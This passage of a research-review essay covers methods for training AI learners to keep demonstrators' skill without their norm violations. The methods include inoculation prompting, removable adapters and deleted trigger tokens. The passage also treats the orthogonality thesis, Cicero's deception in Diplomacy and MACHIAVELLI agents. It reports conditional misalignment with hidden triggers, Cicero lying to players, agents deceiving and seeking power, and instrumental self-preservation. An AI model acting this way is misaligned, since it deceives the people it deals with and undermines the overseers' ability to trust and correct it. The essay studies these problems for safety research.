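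The text for the first adapter can come from an unrelated source, because matching it closely to the task data made no significant difference. For the two-source problem, this suggests training the adapter on text from people who are rude and unpersuasive. An adapter trained on skilled violators would also learn the skill, which would be lost when the developer discarded the adapter. Riché and colleagues faced a version of this problem in a base model, where an adapter for flattery would also have learned to follow instructions, so they attached a temporary module that supplied that ability while the adapter trained.

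They compared the methods in nine setups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one, the training data gave dangerous advice on extreme sports in French, and the aim was to teach French without misalignment. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting or steering did, but kept less of the wanted one. Versions with gates, which learn how strongly to apply the adapter to each token, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. No competing method had a better average on both measures. However, results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is or whether it would hold elsewhere.

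Africa and Holmes got worse results with the basic adapter. They tried to teach their models to include historical background by training them on reckless sports advice. The adapter made the recklessness harder to bring back in two of three models, but it also erased the historical background.

The KL penalty did worst here because the wanted traits had to generalize, unlike the bad medical advice in Azarbal and colleagues' test. To learn to answer everything in French, a model has to change its answers to neutral prompts too, and the penalty limits that change as much as it limits misalignment.

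The adapters' clearest advantage is with behaviour that no instruction can elicit. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases:

- In the first, a model trained on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter of a word by a different amount, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. Asking for the cipher didn't help, because the model couldn't yet write it. With an adapter, the model began to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the data contained no unencoded French.
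- The second used replies that contained hate speech and were all in capitals. The model's safety training made it refuse to write hate speech on request, so inoculation prompting failed. The adapters suppressed the hate speech.
- The third used a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Only the adapters reduced its flattery, and only partly.

Steering worked well in two of these cases. A developer who wants to learn from skilled violators may often be in the second situation, because a well-behaved model is likely to refuse the request that inoculation depends on.

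### Whether the behaviour is gone

Inoculation may tie a bad behaviour to a context without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well under standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training context. The misbehaviour is often far more serious than the behaviour in the training data.

They found it after inoculation on several datasets. In one, the unwanted behaviour was a persona that the original paper's models adopted in 31% of answers without inoculation. Most inoculated models almost never adopted it under ordinary conditions but did so nearly every time the inoculation instruction was present. Some harmless instructions with similar wording also brought the persona back, as did some with the opposite meaning. With a different inoculation instruction, only close variants of that instruction brought it back. A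 routing system that broke the law whenever a dispatcher told it to might be tolerable, but one that also broke the law when told never to do so would be much harder to manage.

Other safeguards have the same weakness. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to put its answers in a code template. GPT-4.1 had seemed unaffected by training on insecure code that users requested for teaching, but it was misaligned 7.1% of the time when questions mentioned a similar purpose. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, reducing the rate with the template to 0.4%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that related cues also bring misalignment back when inoculation is done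 earlier in training.

Developers can't easily predict from wording alone which prompts will bring the bad behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations just before it answered a prompt with its activations in the inoculated training context. For emergent misalignment, the similarity between these activations had an average rank correlation with how strongly the prompt brought the behaviour back of 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one. The correlations for similarity between the texts were 0.67 and 0.51. Comparing activations could help a developer decide which prompts to test, but the study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and it doesn't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

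The meaning of the inoculation instruction matters. In Grant and colleagues' tests, random sentences left 97% of the malice in place and neutral instructions left 95%, but any fixed instruction should work if inoculation only taught a model to associate bad behaviour with extra text. When they changed the system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the conversation, much of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared, and malice also fell for some of the unrelated instructions. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from testing the model in a different context from the one it trained in.

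### Taking away the cue

An inoculation adapter is removed before the model is used, so a prompt can't switch it back on. In three setups where inoculation prompting left unexpected triggers, Riché and colleagues found none added by the basic adapter. The gated versions had some, but they were weaker than those from prompting. An automated search also failed to find prompts that made the basic adapter's models worse than the original models, which is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

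Africa and Holmes used an inoculation instruction that can't be typed. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, trained it to stand for the unwanted trait, used it as the instruction, and deleted it before the model was used. They compared this with inoculation in plain English on a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice. After plain English inoculation, 32% of the model's answers were misaligned when the prompt included the English instruction. The same prompt gave a rate of 0.1% when the model had been inoculated with the token instead.

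The trait was still there, since putting the token back restored it. Someone with access to the weights might recover it by other means, and unusual prompts found by an automated search brought part of it back in two of the three models. The method also failed on the Reddit replies and on sycophancy.

Africa and Holmes compared this with a method that tries to delete the trait. It stores what the model learns from the bad examples in separate weights, then removes those weights. This method suppressed the trait better in almost every case but removed more of the wanted behaviour in two of the three models. In Gemma, 13% of sports answers kept the historical background with this method, compared with 89% with the deleted token. Hiding a violation may preserve more skill than deleting it, provided the developer can control access to the cue.

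### Why the production results look better

Dubiński and colleagues suggest four reasons why inoculation seems to work better in Anthropic's training than in their own experiments:

- In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, which the instruction already makes likely. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, the original instruction later made it misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. A similar experiment with a second model showed a large improvement, but one with a third did not.
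- MacDiarmid and colleagues' own results got worse when they moved away from this arrangement. They rewrote the prompts of existing records and fine-tuned a model on them, and it still became misaligned, especially in tasks where it acted as an agent.
- Their models reason in writing before they answer, and the reasoning may explain why the bad behaviour is acceptable in that case. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training with the reasoning included left a rate of 3.1% under the original instruction, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Most of that drop also appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training text, so something else about the data must have helped.
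- Exploiting a scoring flaw is less closely associated with malice than the behaviours Dubiński and colleagues studied. An instruction may find it easier to break a weak association than a strong one.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested their models without the inoculation instruction, so the reduction of 75 to 90% is weak evidence of how the models behave when a similar cue appears.

The first two reasons matter most for learning from skilled demonstrators. A learner gains new skill from other people by training on behaviour it would not have produced itself. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, conditional misalignment increased as the training replies became less likely under the model's own predictions. It may therefore be hardest to inoculate a learner against the bad conduct of the demonstrators who can teach it the most.

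## When breaking the norm is part of the skill

Skill and values are hardest to separate when breaking a norm helps the demonstrator win, since a lie can secure a better deal and a well-timed betrayal can decide a game. A learner that gives up such methods may perform worse, and a developer needs to know by how much. The separation is easier when the violation doesn't help, as may be true of the toxicity in persuasive Reddit replies.

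### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that ability and values are separable in principle. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island.

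Bostrom argues that an agent could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires, or could have other desires strong enough to override that understanding. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and feel moved to act on them. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

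If the thesis is true, a courier could have all the ability of the best lawbreaker and still sincerely respect the law. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones a developer can build from a given set of records. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal. A developer who starts from a skilled demonstrator's behaviour, or from a model that has already learned it, may have no reliable way to change the values without damaging the ability.

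The thesis also does not establish how well the resulting agent would perform. For example, a poker player who refuses to bluff can be as intelligent as their opponents and still lose money to them.

Changing an agent's final goal may not remove the violation either. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, help with almost any final goal. Deception is also often useful for many different goals, so a demonstrator who lies doesn't necessarily have bad final goals, and a learner with better final goals might still lie unless honesty is one of them. But Bostrom also points out that an agent can benefit from having a final goal of keeping its commitments, because others can safely make deals with it if they can verify that goal. Keeping a norm can therefore improve performance as well as reduce it.

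### How Cicero learned from players who lie

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In each turn they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Nobody has to keep an agreement, and lying is common. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system from Meta that negotiates in English. Meta trained Cicero's language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games between people.

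Plain imitation would have taught Cicero to lie as players do. Suppose a player writes "I'll support your army into Belgium" and then attacks that army. If training pairs this message with the attack, the model learns to promise support when it is planning to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with an "intent", meaning the moves the message suggests the two players will make. Here the intent is the promised support, so the model learns to promise support when it plans to give it. This is a clever way to learn from a dishonest demonstrator because it keeps the persuasive wording and changes only the plan paired with it.

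A second model inferred the intents. It too could have learned from liars that a promise of support predicts an attack, so the researchers trained it on a "truthful" subset of the games. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how they gave each turn a lie score, which was high if a language model assigned a high probability to the next turn opening with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. On a small test set, the final method inferred moves that matched a message's content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

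During play, a planning module chose Cicero's moves and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Several filters then checked each message. One removed messages that made Cicero's planned moves seem less likely, and it caught 65% of mismatches in a test. Another removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as ones revealing an attack to its victim, so Cicero could mislead an opponent by leaving things out.

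The planning module did much less to make Cicero keep its promises. It chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is how well Cicero expects to do and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would take that action after the same conversation. The weight λ was only 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised support, and a human in its place would keep the promise 50% of the time and attack 0.5% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. If u runs from 0 to 1, as game scores do, Cicero should break its word whenever that gains it more than 1.4 percentage points. It also recalculated its plan after every message, so a message could be honest when Cicero sent it and false by the end of the turn.

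Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who did not know it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed this result to keeping its dialogue "largely honest and helpful".

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined Cicero's games in *AI Deception* and disagreed. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so an AI can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany when England believed it. Cicero made the plan before the promise, so a later change of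 mind can't explain this case. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The second lie shows a gap in Cicero's design. Cicero's intents covered only moves on the board, so checking messages against them could not catch lies about anything else. The North Sea promise is more serious because it did concern the board and the filters still let it through.

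The dispute is partly about whether the designers' aims matter. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes grading research on deceptive systems by the harm it could enable, whatever the researchers intended. By that standard, Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest would not excuse the lies it told. For a developer who wants to copy skill without dishonesty, what the system did also matters more than what its designers intended. How often it lied matters too, and a few striking transcripts can't show that.

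*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured deception in 24 new games of Diplomacy between people and copies of Cicero. A program compared what each player had promised with their final moves. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it could not detect vaguer betrayals, such as a false offer of alliance. Despite Cicero's lower rate, people suspected it of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other (14.4% of messages against 7.1%). These suspicions are weak evidence of lying, since the players recognised only five of the 45 deliberate lies that other people told them.

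Cicero therefore seems to have been more honest than its human opponents, though less honest than its creators claimed. It also won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages may have contributed little to that success, so the wins may be only weak evidence that a learner can drop most of its demonstrators' dishonesty and still beat them. In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other with different abilities to communicate. Copies that could discuss their moves gained at most 0.2 more territories than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, copies playing as France gained 2.8 more territories than copies playing as Russia.

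Cicero won mainly through better tactics. Its attempts to persuade people to change their moves succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half as often as people's attempts with each other. The games show that a learner can make up for weaker negotiation with a different skill, but they don't show that an honest negotiator can match a dishonest one at negotiating. Testing this would require a version of Cicero with the same tactics and permission to lie.

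### The price of good conduct in text adventures

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels on the scenes record violations such as deception, theft and killing, along with attempts to gain power. Agents trained only to score points broke more norms than agents that chose at random. Pan and colleagues therefore trained other agents with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowers the estimated value of actions it flags as harmful.

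Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games and added a method that needs no retraining. They take an agent trained for points and mix its action probabilities with those of a classifier that prefers harmless actions:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a).

The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum. Violations and power-seeking are relative to the random agent, which scores 100. The steered results are averages over agents that each avoided one kind of bad conduct.

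| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points, then steered (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, then steered (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

Most of the reward lost under steering seems to come from the method, though Mujtaba and colleagues describe the trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour as necessary. The agent trained for points scored 17.7 points more than the random agent. Steering it halfway preserved only a fifth of this advantage, while training with an artificial conscience preserved 89% with nearly as few violations.

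The formula shows why steering hurts performance so much. Suppose an agent chooses a harmful winning action 90% of the time, a good harmless action 8% of the time, and two useless harmless actions 1% each. The classifier rejects the harmful action but doesn't measure whether the others help to win, so it gives each of them a probability of one third. With α = 0.5, the agent still chooses the harmful action 45% of the time, a useless one 34% of the time, and the good harmless one only 21% of the time. An agent that trains with a penalty can learn which harmless actions lead to points later.

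None of these agents behaved well in absolute terms. The one with the artificial conscience still committed slightly more violations than the random agent, so its result doesn't show how much worse an agent would play if it avoided violations completely. That may also be impossible in these games. Some scenes offer only a choice between a serious violation and a milder one, and Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. Even an agent that used the true labels to avoid one kind of violation committed 82% as many violations overall as the random agent.

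### Kinds of goodness inside a model

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. This is close to testing whether a trained model stores competence and morality separately, as a developer might still hope. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they added an unrelated object to each scene, such as a cheap or expensive watch. The models had to rate each kind of value separately.

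People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. That model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. Several models also rated an object as less valuable when it appeared beside a harmful act. The closed models' grammar ratings were separate from morality, but some of these models still confused morality with price, with a correlation of 0.46 between the two for GPT-5.4 nano.

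Grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings, so the confusion ran mostly in one direction. Cho and colleagues also found this confusion in the models' activations, before and after post-training. Reversing the part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the moral direction raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

If moral information makes some judgements less accurate, training a model purely for performance could weaken that information's influence, even if no example shows bad conduct. Cho and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment has a related cause, but they have not tested this. Their experiments measured ratings, not behaviour. Removing the moral direction did not have reliable effects, so they had to reverse it.

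### Models with similar ability and different alignment

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He et al., 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that alignment is separable from ability. In the paper, alignment means working out which task a user has in mind. For example, a simulated user might want a particular toy excavator but begin by saying "I need something to keep him busy". The model can ask questions before it commits to a task, and it ranks 15 candidates by how likely each is to be right.

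All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on shopping tasks with full instructions, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 means the model ranked the intended product first and 0 means it ranked it last. With the vaguest requests, the models identified the right product between 8% and 54% of the time.

Ability varied much more on the other two benchmarks, which covered professional work and tasks at a computer's command line. Ability explained 43% and 50% of the differences in alignment between models on these benchmarks, and a component unrelated to ability explained another 39% on each. Models that identified the task well in one setting also tended to do so in the others. These percentages are rough because they come from only 14 models.

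Dai and colleagues compared different models, so their results don't contradict those of Cho and colleagues, who looked at how one kind of judgement affects another inside the same model. Suppose one model scores 80 for skill and 30 for conduct, and another scores 80 for both. Conduct can't be predicted from skill in this pair, but training either model to raise its conduct by ten points might still lower its skill by five.

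The two studies also use "alignment" and "value" differently. A con artist also needs to understand what someone wants, so a model could score highly on Dai and colleagues' measure and use that understanding to cheat the user. Neither study measured whether a model can stop breaking a norm and still perform well.

### Measuring what the norm costs

A developer can test this directly by forbidding the violation and letting the learner look for another way to succeed:

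1. Choose a measure of performance that doesn't reward the violation itself. In a negotiation, this could be the value of the final deal, but not the number of lies the other side believed.
2. Train one learner without restrictions and record its score.
3. Block the violating actions in that learner without further training, and record the score again.
4. Train another learner from the same starting point, with the same amount of practice and the violations blocked throughout.
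5. Compare the scores with a baseline, such as a clone of the trusted demonstrators.

Suppose the couriers' routes A, B and C take 30, 20 and 15 minutes, and the trusted couriers average 29. Without restrictions, the learner always takes C. If it trains with C blocked, it finds B and takes 20 minutes, which keeps 9 of the 14 minutes (64%) that the unrestricted learner saved over the trusted couriers. If the developer instead blocks C after training and the system falls back on A, its runs take 30 minutes, slightly worse than the trusted couriers' average. The developer might then wrongly conclude that all of the system's skill lay in breaking the law.

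If nearly all the advantage remains after retraining, the violation was incidental. A partial loss suggests that the violation was instrumental, and the size of the loss estimates how much following the norm reduces performance. If almost none of the advantage remains, the violation may be constitutive of the skill, or the learner may have needed more practice. Repeating step 4 with a larger budget would help distinguish these two cases.

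The test works best where the learner can practise safely, as in a simulator. A learner that has only recorded demonstrations can re-optimise only if those demonstrations contain enough permitted behaviour to complete the task. DexDICE also needs this overlap condition.

A retrained learner can also exploit gaps in the rule. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers detected about 90% of violations on average, but if a learner has ten ways to break the norm and the classifier misses one, the learner may come to use that one all the time. Its score would then understate how much performance it loses by following the norm. The developer should therefore check the retrained learner with a different detector or human reviewers, and count every kind of violation in case the learner has replaced killing with deception.

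Other people's reactions can change the result too. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, players knew that they might be facing an AI, and judging by their own labels, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. Once people know that a learner never lies, they may exploit it more, or they may trust it and offer it better deals. A test against opponents who don't know about the norm would miss both effects.
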